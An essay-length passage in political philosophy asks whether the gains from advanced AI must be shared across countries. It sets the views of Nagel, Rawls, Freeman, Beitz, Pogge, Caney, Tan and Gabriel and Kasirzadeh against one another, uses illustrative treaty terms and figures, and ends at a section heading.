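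Kordana and Tabachnick make a narrower criticism. They agree that it makes little sense to argue about tax policy without a prior conception of distributive justice, but they think Murphy and Nagel's case is strong for some conceptions and weaker for others. It is weaker for what they call "pre-institutional" theories, on which people have some claims before any institutions exist, and it may also be weaker for theories that don't try to maximize anything. The difference principle does maximize, since it calls for making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and this leaves little room for a separate idea of a fair tax. If justice required only that nobody fall below a minimum income, many tax systems could meet that requirement, and a government could choose among them by asking who benefits or who can best bear the cost.

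Murphy and Nagel can accept much of this. Verbeek points out that they use a version of the benefit principle. They say that if the distribution of income were already just, each person should pay tax until another dollar of public spending is worth as much to her as another dollar of her own. The Swedish economist Erik Lindahl had proposed essentially the same rule. The principle makes sense once the background is fair, and Rawls holds the same about ordinary contracts.

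### What makes the domestic argument work

Five features of a state support the domestic argument, though philosophers disagree about which are necessary. Murphy and Nagel depend most on the second, while Rawls's argument from background justice depends most on the fourth. A state has these features only to a degree, so an agreement between states might have weaker versions of some of them. Where all five are missing, people may still have humanitarian duties, and a cosmopolitan would say they have duties of justice too, but the comparison with domestic tax would no longer support the claim about justice.

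1. **A common authority.** The same legislature and courts cover everyone whose shares are in question, so people can judge the property, contract and tax rules as one system.
2. **Rules that define ownership.** The law settles what each person has a right to keep, sell and exclude others from. Rules that only govern trade between people who already own things would not support Murphy and Nagel's argument.
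3. **No real exit.** Rawls describes political society as one that people enter only by birth and leave only by death. A right to emigrate doesn't make a person's acceptance of the state voluntary, as leaving a church can be, because she would usually have to give up her home, language and work. People who could easily leave could refuse unfair terms, but people who can't leave depend on the terms being fair.
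4. **Power to revise and enforce.** Fair deals gradually erode a fair background, so someone has to be able to change the rules on inheritance or tax as wealth accumulates, and to make people comply. A single transfer could not do this.
5. **Action in the name of those bound.** In a constitutional democracy, Rawls says, political power is the power of equal citizens as a body, even when the state uses it against citizens who disagree with a particular law. Those citizens can demand a justification from people who claim to act for them. An occupying army might have the other four features without claiming to act for the people it governs.

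## Does the political conception leave states free to bargain?

Domestic tax law can be based on justice partly because a state makes rules in the name of people who cannot easily leave. Thomas Nagel, co-author of *The Myth of Ownership*, thinks nothing like this exists between states, so a treaty can be very unequal without being unjust. On his version of the political conception, states may bargain over almost everything once they respect human rights and relieve severe need, though Rawls's version gives them less freedom.

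### Why Nagel confines justice to the state

Nagel made this argument in his 2005 essay "The Problem of Global Justice" (Spanish translation, Nagel 2015). He first distinguishes justice from humanitarian concern. Humanitarian duties depend on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, whereas justice depends on how people's positions compare and what causes the differences. A society can therefore be unjust even if nobody in it is close to starving.

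Nagel gives two reasons for thinking that justice in this comparative sense needs a state. The first comes from Hobbes. A just system requires huge numbers of people to coordinate for a long time, and each needs to know that the others will do their part. He thinks only law can give them this assurance, with a central authority to settle the rules and enough force to back them up. Without a state, even people who care about justice can do little more than hope for institutions they could support.

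The second reason is that a state forces its members to obey laws that it makes in their name, though most of them never chose to belong to it. Each member has what the essay calls a "dual role" (quoted in Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice*, 2018), as a subject of the system and as one of the people for whom it acts. Members therefore share responsibility for the inequalities the system produces. If some children have worse prospects only because their parents are poor, citizens are entitled to ask why they should accept this.

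A large effect on someone is not enough to create this entitlement. A country's immigration laws may change a foreigner's life more than anything her own government does, but the country does not make those laws in her name or ask her to uphold them. Nagel concludes that the country owes her respect for her human rights, and in some cases rescue or asylum, but not equal consideration of her interests.

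Suppose the same AI model replaces a call-center worker in Ohio and another in Manila. The Ohio worker can ask why American property, contract and tax law lets the model's owners keep so much of the gain. On Nagel's view, the Manila worker can ask that kind of question only of the Philippine government, even if she lost more.

Nagel thinks international institutions don't change this, because governments create them by negotiating for their own populations. The institutions act for states and reach individuals only through them. He therefore holds that justice does not apply to a "voluntary association or contract among independent parties concerned to advance their common interests" (quoted in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, 2016). He says this is true even when members would lose a great deal by leaving. He also considers a sliding scale, on which people who share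 weaker institutions owe each other weaker duties of justice, but doubts that trade rules create even these.

A treaty between states is thus what he calls a "pure" contract. The landless man who accepted $8 an hour could complain about the inheritance laws that left him with no better choice, because he and his employer lived under the same laws. A government that accepts poor terms for access to compute can't make the equivalent complaint, because the states share no tax and property law, and nobody had a duty to keep their starting positions fair.

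Most terms of an AI agreement would then be open to negotiation, including prices, profit shares and voting rights. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization joined voluntarily and can vote in its council, but on this view that doesn't give them a claim of justice on China's compute.

### What Nagel does not leave to bargaining

Some duties hold between all people, whether or not they share institutions. Everyone has rights against violence, slavery and coercion. People must also rescue others from extreme danger if they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own aims. If an AI system could warn a region of a coming famine and its owner could supply it cheaply, the owner and the owner's government would have a humanitarian reason to supply it, even if the region had nothing to offer in return.

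Nagel adds two limits on self-interested bargaining between states. Under the first, a state that actively supports or helps to perpetuate an unjust regime commits what he calls a secondary offense against justice. Selling an AI surveillance system to a government that uses it to persecute a minority would probably count, even if both governments gained. The second limit is humanity toward poor societies, which Nagel thinks states can best show by letting those societies profit from their low labor costs. He calls it indecent for rich countries to subsidize their own farmers when this shuts out farmers in developing countries.

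AI could make Nagel's preferred remedy, open markets, less useful to poor countries if it automates work they now do cheaply, as Dennis and colleagues fear. States would then have to temper their bargaining with humane concern in some other way, such as by providing cheap access to models or direct aid. Nagel did not discuss this case, but his reason for opening markets seems to apply equally to these alternatives.

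Nagel's view also gives rich states a reason to keep international bodies weak. They want effective institutions to deal with shared problems, but an authority that could impose its decisions would face demands for democracy and a fair distribution of benefits. Nagel thinks this is one reason powerful states resist creating such authorities. An AI organization that runs on consensus and voluntary gifts would avoid those demands.

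### Is the link between coercion and equality convincing?

Nagel finds the choice between cosmopolitanism and the political conception difficult, and says only that the political conception is probably correct. He admits that birth in a particular country is as arbitrary as birth in a particular family. He also notes that his view suits people in rich nations very well, though this alone does not make it false.

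The weak point is the step from responsibility to equality. The Pomona College notes, written for a 2018 philosophy course, record that neither a student nor the teacher could see what being responsible for a society's rules has to do with reducing the effects of luck. Two other participants wondered whether the argument weakens the case for equality under a dictatorship, where people have less responsibility for the rules. That would be strange, since the subjects of a dictatorship seem to have more to complain about.

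Nagel anticipates part of this worry in a footnote on colonial rule. He replies that a colonial government claims authority and expects its subjects to support its laws, supposedly for their own good, so in a broad sense it governs in their name. But a tyrant might rule by force alone and make no such claim, like the ruler in Walton's *Justice, Authority, and the World Order* (2009) who starves his people and builds monuments to himself. If justice applies only where a ruler claims to govern in people's name, this tyrant seems not to be unjust. If enforcing rules on people is enough for justice to apply, he is unjust, but Walton argues that justice then applies to some international bodies too. Cohen and Sabel make similar points about trade rules, and Abizadeh does so about borders.

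*Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* raises a different difficulty for Nagel. If an inequality is morally neutral in itself, someone's responsibility for it can't by itself make it unjust. If it is bad in itself, it is also bad between countries, and people have some reason to build institutions that could reduce it. Nagel has to deny that they have this reason. He says nobody has a duty to enter into the relationship that creates obligations of justice, just as nobody has a duty to marry and have children. For AI, the question is whether an arbitrary gap between countries gives their governments any reason to set up a common authority. Someone who thinks it does has moved some way toward the cosmopolitan view.

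### Other reasons for drawing the line at the border

Michael Blake, Samuel Freeman and Brian Barry also distinguish domestic from global cooperation, but they do not all rely on Nagel's idea of acting in someone's name.

Blake starts from autonomy, a person's capacity to direct her own life. Coercion threatens it, so a state that coerces people has to justify itself to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that, for Blake, egalitarian principles provide this justification, because domestic law shapes people's most basic economic dealings and enforces their rights. As Nagel summarizes it, Blake concludes that the international community should worry about absolute deprivation but not relative deprivation. On this view, an AI agreement would have to address people who can't meet basic needs, but a comfortable country that was falling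 behind would have no claim to catch up.

Freeman's reason, given in the chapter *The Law of Peoples* in his book on Rawls, is that the difference principle needs legislators, judges and officials to apply it, and a single system of property and contract for them to apply it to. The world has neither. Sending money from rich countries to poor ones each year would follow a different principle, since the difference principle shapes how people produce and own wealth as well as how they divide it.

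Freeman considers a narrower version that would apply only to global institutions and the gains from trade. An AI treaty might apply it by taxing exports of AI services and giving the proceeds to the world's poorest people. Freeman objects that such a tax might discourage trade, and that it would reach only a small part of the world's wealth. When he wrote, the United States exported about 11 percent of what it produced. The second objection would be somewhat weaker if AI firms earned most of their profits abroad. He also accepts that Rawls's view allows a partial distributive principle, or something like a global minimum, if global economic institutions became extensive enough.

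Writers such as Charles Beitz argued that global trade amounts to a scheme of social cooperation. Barry objected that trade is not the kind of cooperation that creates duties of fair play. He pointed out that people exchanged pottery and weapons in prehistoric times without forming a single enterprise with their trading partners. "No more did the spice trade unite East and West," he wrote in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

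If Barry is right, selling subscriptions to a model in 150 countries does not make the seller and the buyers partners. His argument applies less to a joint project. If ten states pooled chips, data and researchers to train a model, each would contribute to a common product and could reasonably expect a fair share of it. This duty to share fairly would hold only among the ten.

### Rawls's principles for relations between peoples

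Rawls extends his theory to foreign relations in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagines representatives of separate peoples choosing rules without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. A people, in his sense, is a society with a common government and political culture. Its representatives want to protect just institutions at home and have no interest in wealth beyond what that requires. Rawls thinks they would accept eight principles:

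1. Peoples are free and independent, and others must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties and other undertakings.
3. They are equals and take part in making the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defense but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honor human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent society.

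The list contains no difference principle. Rawls explains why with an example of two societies that start out equally rich, say with an income of $20,000 per person. One saves, builds industry and reaches $60,000, while the other prefers a more leisurely life and reaches $30,000. A permanent redistributive rule would tax the first for the second's benefit as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds this unacceptable because the second society chose its path and got what it wanted.

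Freeman notes that the example assumes the people of the poorer society freely endorse its choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls extends the same respect to some undemocratic societies. Rawls calls these societies "decent", meaning that they are peaceful, honor basic human rights and consult their members in some way. Their citizens could become poor through policies they had no part in choosing.

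The example supports a country's claim to AI wealth that it earned by investing early, but not every advantage in AI is earned this way. If a government wanted to build data centers but another country's export controls kept it from buying chips, it didn't choose to fall behind.

### How far the duty of assistance reaches

Rawls's eighth principle is a duty to assist "burdened" societies, which are peaceful but lack the institutions, skills or resources to govern themselves decently. Assistance is meant to enable a society to manage its own affairs and sustain just or decent institutions, and it may stop once the society can do so. So a well-governed country can be poor and still fall outside the duty.

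Freeman insists that this is a duty of justice, not charity, so failing to help would wrong a burdened people. He compares it to the duty to save for future generations, and infers that governments must meet it before they work out fair shares among their own citizens. It can also be expensive, since it may require years of support for schools, infrastructure and farming. John Tasioulas, in *Global justice without end?*, agrees with Rawls that the duty should have a target and a cutoff, but finds Rawls's target too low, because a society can meet it by becoming merely decent.

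Rawls regards a people's political culture as the main cause of its wealth and cites Japan, which prospered with few natural resources. He therefore expects that advice and training will often matter more than money. The UN's planned network for AI capacity building fits this idea better than a fund that pays out AI profits would. But his generalization may not hold for AI. If AI mainly benefits whoever has the chips, a country will need more than good government to get a share of the gains.

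The target of the duty of assistance can also change with technology. Rawls defines basic needs partly by what people need to use the rights and opportunities of their own society. If a country's schools, courts and banks came to depend on AI, citizens who could not use it might be unable to take part in ordinary life. The duty would then cover basic access to AI, but probably not access to the most powerful models, unless people needed them for the same purpose.

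### Rawls's test for trade terms

Above the cutoff, Rawls still restricts how peoples deal with one another. He expects them to set up cooperative bodies, and Freeman says the one for trade would resemble the World Trade Organization but focus mainly on fairness and not be controlled by richer nations. Where appropriate, these bodies would have judicial powers to settle disputes. Critics object that Rawls's principles would let powerful societies impose economic rules that keep others poor. Freeman replies that peoples must test their trade practices against the rules that representatives would accept without knowing their own wealth or power.

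A representative who did not know whether her people would be the supplier or the customer would have a strong reason to reject a clause that lets an AI supplier cut off a customer state whenever it likes. She might accept a clause that allows suspension after an attack, with notice and a hearing, because her people could need it in either role. She would have less reason to insist on equal profits, since Rawls assumes that she wants only enough to keep her people's institutions just.

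Freeman does not treat existing inequalities as fair, either. He thinks Rawls could have supported a temporary global principle of redistribution to make up for past conquest and exploitation. Payments from AI profits on this ground would compensate for past wrongs and would end once the compensation was complete.

The table applies the two views to possible terms of an AI agreement. Most of the entries are inferences, since neither philosopher discussed AI.

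| Possible term | Nagel | Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for people facing famine or preventable disease | Owed to anyone in severe need until they are out of danger | Owed as part of meeting basic needs |
| Training and infrastructure for a state that cannot yet govern itself decently | Not owed as distributive justice, though there may be a secondary duty to support just institutions | Owed until the state can run its own affairs |
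| A yearly share of AI profits for a stable but poorer country | Negotiable | Negotiable, unless it compensates for a past wrong |
| Prices and conditions for using a model | Negotiable within the limits of humanity | Negotiable under rules that peoples could accept without knowing their own power |
| Compute that a state has already promised | Owed because of the agreement | Owed because peoples must keep their treaties |
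| Surveillance tools for a government that persecutes its people | Wrong to supply, because it makes the supplier complicit | Wrong to supply, because peoples must honor human rights |

### When inequality destroys equal standing

Rawls writes that inequality between peoples can become unjust through its effects on relations among them and on the basic structure they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two examples. A gap in wealth might be so deep that a poor people could no longer negotiate treaties as an equal, or it might tempt a rich people to interfere in a poorer one's affairs. In either case, justice would give peoples a reason to reduce the gap. Rawls thought such effects unlikely among well-ordered peoples, who would be satisfied with what they had and would respect one another. Today's governments are often neither satisfied nor respectful, so these effects may matter more than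 he expected.

Republican political philosophers, most famously Philip Pettit, have a stricter standard. They hold that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Their usual example is a slave whose master is kind but could become cruel, so the slave has to behave accordingly. They call this domination and argue that states can be dominated too. A country that has to guess what a stronger one will tolerate has already lost some of its independence, even if the stronger one has made no threat.

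Reliance on foreign AI could produce this kind of power. Suppose a government pays $50 million a year for models that run its tax office and hospitals. Before signing, it could have kept its old systems. Three years later, its staff have forgotten how those systems worked, and switching to another supplier would cost $300 million. At renewal, the supplier's government could demand concessions worth almost that much, such as higher fees or a favorable vote on technical standards. The customer state accepted each contract freely, but its bargaining position has become much weaker.

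This example does not show that dependence has already gone that far. Microsoft estimates that most working-age people in the Global South don't use generative AI, so most of these countries could probably lose access without losing control of their affairs. Dependence also doesn't amount to domination by itself. Many countries import nearly all their oil, but a country that can buy from several sellers has little to fear from any one of them. A government has some protection too if it has downloaded models that it can run on its own chips, since the developer can't take them back.

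The danger grows when a country's basic services need AI that it cannot run itself and that only one or two foreign states could supply. The choice of suppliers could become this narrow because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute. The draft American warning to Pax Silica members about joining China's organization suggests how a supplier might use its position.

Nagel would probably not regard even severe dependence as a matter of distributive justice, since he thinks a voluntary association does not become an authority just because it is hard to leave. Rawls would have grounds to object once a people could no longer negotiate as an equal. A republican would object earlier, as soon as the supplier could withdraw the service at will.

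On either view, the remedy need not involve a share of the profits. A treaty could require long notice before a supplier withdraws access, let customers keep a working copy of the model, or send disputes to an independent tribunal. These clauses place little burden on a supplier that never meant to use its power. Because no member of the World AI Cooperation Organization can force another into arbitration, a small state that lost access to a larger member's models would have to rely on persuasion.

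## Does the cosmopolitan conception make sharing a duty?

Under Nagel's and Rawls's principles, a stable but poorer country that wants a yearly share of another country's AI profits generally has to bargain for it. Cosmopolitans think its people may already have a claim to a share. Lowry (2008), in *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism*, describes the full version of the view, in which everyone owes egalitarian justice to everyone else and borders could lose their value if circumstances changed. He adds that most self-described cosmopolitans are less extreme.

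Cosmopolitans need not want a world government. In a chapter of *Sovereign Justice* (2011), edited by Aurélio, De Angelis and Queiroz, Adam Etinson distinguishes moral cosmopolitanism, the view that all human beings deserve equal moral consideration, from the political ideal of a world state. The editors cite the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, who holds that a moral cosmopolitan can defend national self-determination if it serves individuals best.

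Some cosmopolitans argue from the institutions that already connect people across borders. Others think the claims would hold even if no such institutions existed.

### Extending Rawls to the whole world

Charles Beitz (1979) and Thomas Pogge (1989) accepted most of Rawls's theory but thought he was wrong to apply it only within a country's borders. They kept his premises that justice applies to the basic structure, because it shapes people's prospects, and that people should choose principles of justice without knowing undeserved facts about themselves. The rest of their argument has three steps.

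1. Trade, investment and the rules that govern them produce benefits and burdens that would not exist if countries were self-sufficient. These rules also shape people's prospects without their consent.
2. Borders therefore don't mark the edge of social cooperation, and nobody deserves their citizenship. The people choosing principles must not know which country they belong to. Pogge calls nationality "one further deep contingency", like race, gender and class.
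3. They would have the same reasons as before to choose the difference principle, and it would now apply to the worst-off people in the world.

Suppose states could adopt one of three sets of rules for trade in AI services. Under the first, people in rich countries typically earn $90,000 a year and the world's poorest earn $2,000. Under the second, the figures are $80,000 and $4,000. Under the third, everyone earns $3,000. The second satisfies a global difference principle because the poorest do best under it, even though it leaves a twentyfold income gap.

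Rawls separated the choice of principles for a society from the choice of principles for foreign relations. Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, contrasts this with a single global session, in which the parties could even ask "whether, and in what form, there should be states". He lists Brian Barry among the philosophers who had considered the global version. Barry later denied that trade makes people partners in a common enterprise.

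Barry's objection raises the question of how much cooperation is enough for strong distributive principles to apply. Beitz agrees that if two self-sufficient countries began to trade apples for pears, it would be odd for one of them suddenly to have to share its whole income with the other, when nearly all of that income still came from work at home. But he thinks strong distributive principles apply above some threshold, once people live under economic institutions that they can't avoid and that greatly affect their lives. He compares the world to a country with a prosperous, close-knit region. People there may deal mostly with one another, but few would say that this entitles them to keep their wealth from the rest of the country.

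Beitz does not say exactly where the threshold lies, and this is the weakest part of the argument. If the world is still below it, his fallback principle requires people to share only the gains from global cooperation. Freeman objects that such a limited principle would reach only a small part of the world's wealth, and this objection applies here too.

A critic could also say that trade is voluntary, so states that trade have accepted the terms. Beitz replies that a poor country with one export crop may not be able to afford to withdraw. It accepts the terms a stronger partner sets, and the causes of its weakness, such as scarce resources or past injustice, are usually beyond its control.

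Lowry develops this reply by asking what makes the parties keep an unequal agreement. Sometimes trust is enough, though rarely between states. Inside a country, an authority enforces the terms "from above". Between a rich state and a poor one, Lowry thinks, the rich state often enforces them "from the side" through its own power. The poor state complies because the rich one could badly damage its interests, even if it never makes a threat. Nagel treats such agreements as voluntary contracts, which Lowry thinks is inaccurate.

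Lowry concludes that rich states that cooperate with poorer ones must help build institutions that could justify the terms of cooperation to everyone. The duty depends on that cooperation, and he is not convinced that a state would do wrong by ending it altogether, though he thinks this would usually be imprudent. A state that kept its AI models at home and stopped dealing with poorer countries might therefore escape the duty.

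Beitz argued that even self-sufficient societies would agree to redistribute natural resources, so that each had a fair chance to support just institutions and meet its members' basic needs. He thought nobody deserves the gold that happens to lie under their country. A person's talents are part of who she is, which may give her some right to them, but gold belongs to nobody until someone takes it. This argument fits the minerals in a chip more easily than it fits a trained model, which is largely a product of human work.

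### Claims between people who share no institutions

Simon Caney argues that justice does not depend on cooperation. He imagines two societies, one prosperous and the other extremely poor, that know about each other but have never had any contact. Each has a nurse, and the two nurses have the same abilities and needs and work equally hard. If the nurse in the rich society gets far more, something should justify the difference. Effort, talent and need can't, because the nurses are alike in all three. They differ only in where they live, which is a matter of luck. Caney concludes that the richer nurse isn't entitled to more. Since the two societies share no institutions, the unfairness can't depend on shared institutions either.

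Tan reaches a similar conclusion from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be disadvantaged by circumstances they did not choose, such as their birthplace. But Tan's test concerns rules. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that people could reasonably reject a global order that turns arbitrary facts about persons into advantages for some. He therefore objects to the rules that give states exclusive control of their territory, whereas Caney would find the gap unfair even if there were no common rules.

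Tan also denies that duties of justice arise only where institutions already exist. In his chapter for Aurélio and colleagues, he suggests that people who can't avoid affecting one another have a duty to create institutions that make their dealings fair. He notes that Rawls recognized a natural duty to establish just institutions where they are missing. Nagel denies that anyone has such a duty. But if Tan is right, governments can't defend an unequal division of AI's gains by pointing out that no common authority exists, since they may be at fault for not creating one.

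Tan finds Nagel's position perverse for another reason. It protects the people in whose name a state acts, who already have some influence, and leaves out the outsiders who are most vulnerable to the state's decisions.

The hardest objection to Caney's view comes from a story Michael Blake has used. In it, the world has become perfectly just, by whatever standard the reader prefers, when the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Its inhabitants each own a few diamonds, which make them much richer than the average person elsewhere. A pure egalitarian has to say that they must share. Critics find it strange that a just world could become unjust only because people learned that others were better off. They conclude that equality matters within relationships, where inequality can let some people dominate or marginalize others, but not in itself.

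An egalitarian can reply that the discovery only revealed an existing unfairness. If luck can't justify a gap, the gap was already unfair while Atlantis was under water. This reply makes the position consistent but gives no new reason to accept it.

Another problem with Caney's example is that it supports relieving poverty more strongly than it supports global equality. Because his second society is extremely poor, a reader may feel only that the rich society should relieve severe need, and Nagel would agree. The example would test equality alone if it compared a nurse who earns $60,000 with one who earns $30,000, and neither lacked anything essential. Many people who would gladly help the destitute would hesitate to say that the second nurse has a claim on the first.

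In *Critical Remarks on Simon Caney's Humanity-Centered Approach to Global Justice*, Julian Culp (2016) criticizes the method behind the argument. He notes that Caney claims to use reflective equilibrium, in which a philosopher adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Culp argues that this method does not allow a clean separation between justifying a principle and applying it. If so, Caney can't first justify principles for all human beings and then consider the practices they are meant to govern. The objection would make Caney's defense of his conclusion inconsistent, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

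### Do the world's rules harm the poor?

In his later work, Pogge relies on the duty not to harm others, which people accept more widely than any duty of equality. He argues that rich states have imposed global rules that foreseeably keep many people poor, so their poverty violates their rights and is not simply a need that others have failed to meet.

One of his examples is how governments treat whoever holds power in another country. If a general seizes power and imprisons his opponents, other countries will usually still let him sell the nation's oil and borrow in its name. The oil sales pay for his army, and later governments may have to repay the loans. The prospect of this money also gives other generals a reason to attempt a coup. Rich countries get oil and other resources, while most people in the countries that export them receive little of the proceeds.

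Pogge's critics mostly agree that global poverty is unjust but doubt that he has shown who causes it. A claim of harm needs a baseline, meaning how well off the person would have been otherwise. Alan Patten objects that Pogge's baseline is what the poor would have in an ideally just world, and that failing to bring about such a world isn't the same as causing poverty. Mathias Risse thinks the usual baseline is what would have happened without any interaction. By that measure, contact with rich countries may have made the poor better off, since most people in history were extremely poor.

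Pogge answers that he uses a different baseline. He compares the present rules with reasonable alternatives that would leave fewer people without what they have a human right to. Suppose a farmer lives on $3 a day now. She would have lived on $2 if her country had never dealt with rich ones, and would live on $6 under different rules that states could feasibly adopt. By Risse's measure she has gained $1 a day, and by Pogge's she has lost $3.

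Pogge's measure is reasonable in at least some cases. A factory owner who leaves a cheap safety guard off a machine harms the worker who loses a finger, even if the worker would have been poorer without the job. But the comparison works because the owner clearly controls the machine. Joshua Cohen objects that development economists also trace poverty to geography, natural resources and political culture, and disagree about how much each contributes. He accuses Pogge of considering only whether poor countries cause their own poverty or rich ones do. Even with his new baseline, Pogge still has to show that different rules would have brought the farmer to $6.

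Applying Pogge's argument to AI would require naming particular rules, showing that they keep people poor, and describing a workable alternative. An easy case would be a military ruler who sold his country's minerals to a chip manufacturer and kept the money, because the buyer would be relying on the practice Pogge criticizes. A country that is slow to adopt AI because it lacks electricity would be a harder case, unless rules made elsewhere had helped cause the shortage.

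Claims can also rest on colonial history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Lea Ypi holds that colonialism was wrong because colonizers imposed unequal and non-reciprocal political terms, which would be wrong even without atrocities. Shuk Ying Chan's 2025 work draws on the ideas of the leaders of decolonization. She treats inequality between countries as one of several kinds of objectionable hierarchy, along with unfair treaties and trade rules, and thinks that full decolonization would probably require abolishing capitalism.

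Claims to repair depend on who did what to whom. They give former colonizers duties to their former colonies, which may not be the poorest countries, but they don't give rich states in general a duty to help poor ones. Britain and France might therefore owe a great deal, though they have much less compute than the United States. Repair could justify some payments out of AI's gains, but it would be a poor guide to dividing those gains among everyone.

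### What a cosmopolitan would ask of an AI agreement

A cosmopolitan would judge an agreement by what it does for individual people. Suppose a country of 20 million people receives $400 million worth of compute a year, or $20 per person. If the government uses it all to run a surveillance system, the agreement has enriched the state but left its people no better off, and perhaps worse off. A cosmopolitan would count this as a failure, even if the two governments had agreed on a price and were satisfied.

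Beitz says that a global difference principle applies to people and doesn't require transfers from rich countries as such to poor countries as such. The principle could also require a government to reduce inequality at home if this helped the world's worst-off group. So a cosmopolitan would want terms that help the gains reach people, not just their governments, such as free access for public clinics, cash payments to poor households, or published accounts of who has used the compute.

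Governments that stress their sovereignty, as the signatories of the New Delhi Declaration did, would probably resist such conditions. Cosmopolitans can share some of this worry, because a donor that supervises another country's clinics gains power over that country. Beitz thinks a state's claim to non-interference depends on how just its institutions are. On his view, a democratic government that shares its gains fairly could reasonably object to the conditions, but a ruler who keeps the gains for himself could not.

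People in countries that have not signed, such as those outside the World AI Cooperation Organization, would count too. On Caney's view, a child whose government refused to join, or was never invited, has the same claim as a child whose government joined.

Negotiators may reply that if outsiders get the same benefits, no government will accept the burdens of joining, such as limits on dangerous research. This is a serious difficulty, because a treaty needs members to help anyone. A cosmopolitan could answer that only some benefits should depend on joining. Signatories might get extra compute or a say in technical standards, while tools for diagnosing disease or teaching children to read would go to everyone. Members could also withhold dangerous capabilities from outsiders for safety reasons without denying them everything else.

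For a cosmopolitan, a treaty on sharing AI's gains spells out a duty that states already have. Parents owe their children support before any court sets an amount, and a court order only sets the sum and lets someone collect it. If people already have a claim to some of AI's gains, a treaty does the same. A state that withdrew would end its legal commitment but not its duty. A poor country's government that accepted a bad deal would not give up its citizens' claims, because those claims were never the government's to trade. A state that is only giving people their share can't fairly ask for payment, though it may ask for evidence that the money reached them.

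### Who pays, and who decides?

Suppose cosmopolitans are right and people in poorer countries have a claim to $100 billion a year of AI's gains, which three rich states have to provide. State A has 70 percent of the three states' AI profits and 50 percent of their combined income, State B has 20 and 30 percent, and State C has 10 and 20 percent. If they pay in proportion to profits, A owes $70 billion and C owes $10 billion. If they pay in proportion to income, A owes $50 billion and C $20 billion. Someone relying on Pogge's argument about harm would divide the bill by responsibility for bad rules, and someone relying on colonial history would divide it by past wrongs. Inside a country, a legislature chooses among these ways of dividing the bill, but no body has the authority to choose for these three states.

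It is also unclear who should act. Although the claims belong to individuals, Beitz thinks states may be better placed than individuals to meet them, since states can already tax and spend. Ypi (2008) goes further and defends a "statist" cosmopolitanism, in which states have moral standing of their own and are the most relevant agents of global justice. Etinson prefers a division of labor in which institutions have the duties to provide things and individuals mainly have to avoid doing harm. Under any of these arrangements, an engineer at an AI company would not have to work out what she personally owes to every poor person in the world, but her share may go uncollected until suitable institutions exist.

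State A's government might say that its own workers come first, especially if AI has taken their jobs. Tan answers that a group can't decide how to share resources among its members until it knows which resources are rightfully its own. A club, for example, has to pay its taxes before it divides what is left. David Miller objects that this comparison is misleading because a country's duties to its own poor are also duties of justice, while a club's projects usually are not. Tan replies that clubs and associations also have internal rules of fairness, and that a state's laws still take priority over those rules. He makes an exception for extreme scarcity, when a government may save its own people first. A country with large AI profits would find it hard to claim that exception.

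If A refuses to pay, B and C have to decide whether to cover its share. With no government to make everyone contribute, a state can say that paying alone would be unfair or useless. Nagel took this problem of assurance from Hobbes, but Beitz thinks states risk less than people without a government. A person who restrains herself in Hobbes's anarchy may be killed, while a state that pays when others don't becomes somewhat poorer than its rivals. He also notes that states can gradually improve matters by adjusting the institutions they already share. The lack of a world authority makes justice harder to achieve, but he thinks only a permanent obstacle would count against the ideal itself.

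Competition in AI makes this reply weaker than it was for ordinary trade. A state that believes falling behind would put its security at risk will not see sharing before others do as a small loss.

The lack of an authority also makes enforcement difficult. People can normally enforce duties of justice, so a poorer country might ask why it may not copy the models it has a claim to benefit from. Within a state, someone entitled to a welfare payment must apply for it and may not take the money from a neighbor, because officials and courts can decide her claim. Poorer countries have no such court to decide theirs. If each of them judged its own claim, the strongest would probably take the most, and if A judged what it owed, it would probably pay too little. Lowry therefore wants an authority that answers to everyone. A voluntary fund, such as the one the UN has proposed, could collect and spend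 contributions but could not settle what each state owes.

Even so, a state can often work out part of its duty alone. State C does not know whether it owes $10 billion or $20 billion, but it owes at least $10 billion whether the states divide the bill by profits or by income. Its uncertainty is a reason to delay only the second $10 billion. If Tan is right that people must create just institutions where none exist, C also has a duty to help set up a body that could decide whether it owes the rest.

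## Does everyone have a claim on advanced AI itself?

Beitz, Pogge and Caney would treat AI as one more source of wealth for rich countries to share, like oil revenue. Another argument is that people have a claim on the technology itself, regardless of what they may be owed from rich countries' other income.

Older inventions show the difference between withholding a technology and sharing it. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations because it brought them business. Other doctors took it up only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar design in 1723. In contrast, when Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let every other carmaker use the patent for free. The belt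 has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The Chamberlens were certainly ungenerous, but it is harder to say whether they also wronged the women who died. That depends on whether those women had a claim on the forceps.

### The Central Claim

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) begin with these two inventions and argue that there is such a claim. Both work at Google DeepMind but write in their own name. Their Central Claim is that advanced technologies belong to the world, meaning that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use". They count a technology as advanced if it changes many parts of life and can create enormous value if people distribute and use it well. They think AI will probably qualify, but if it doesn't, the claim may not cover it.

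"Everyone" includes people who did nothing to develop the technology. "Materially" means that an opportunity to benefit isn't enough. A free chatbot does not benefit a woman whose village has no electricity. She could still benefit indirectly, through a clinic that uses AI or a payment from AI profits.

The claim is limited. It is separate from the rights to help govern AI and to be protected from its risks, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably also have. It does not require equal shares, since some people may deserve more than others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also call it "mechanism agnostic", so free access, subsidies, a fund or even ordinary sales could satisfy it, provided that prices don't keep people out. Other considerations can sometimes outweigh it.

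They support it with five arguments, each with gaps that they expect the others to fill.

### Human rights and essential goods

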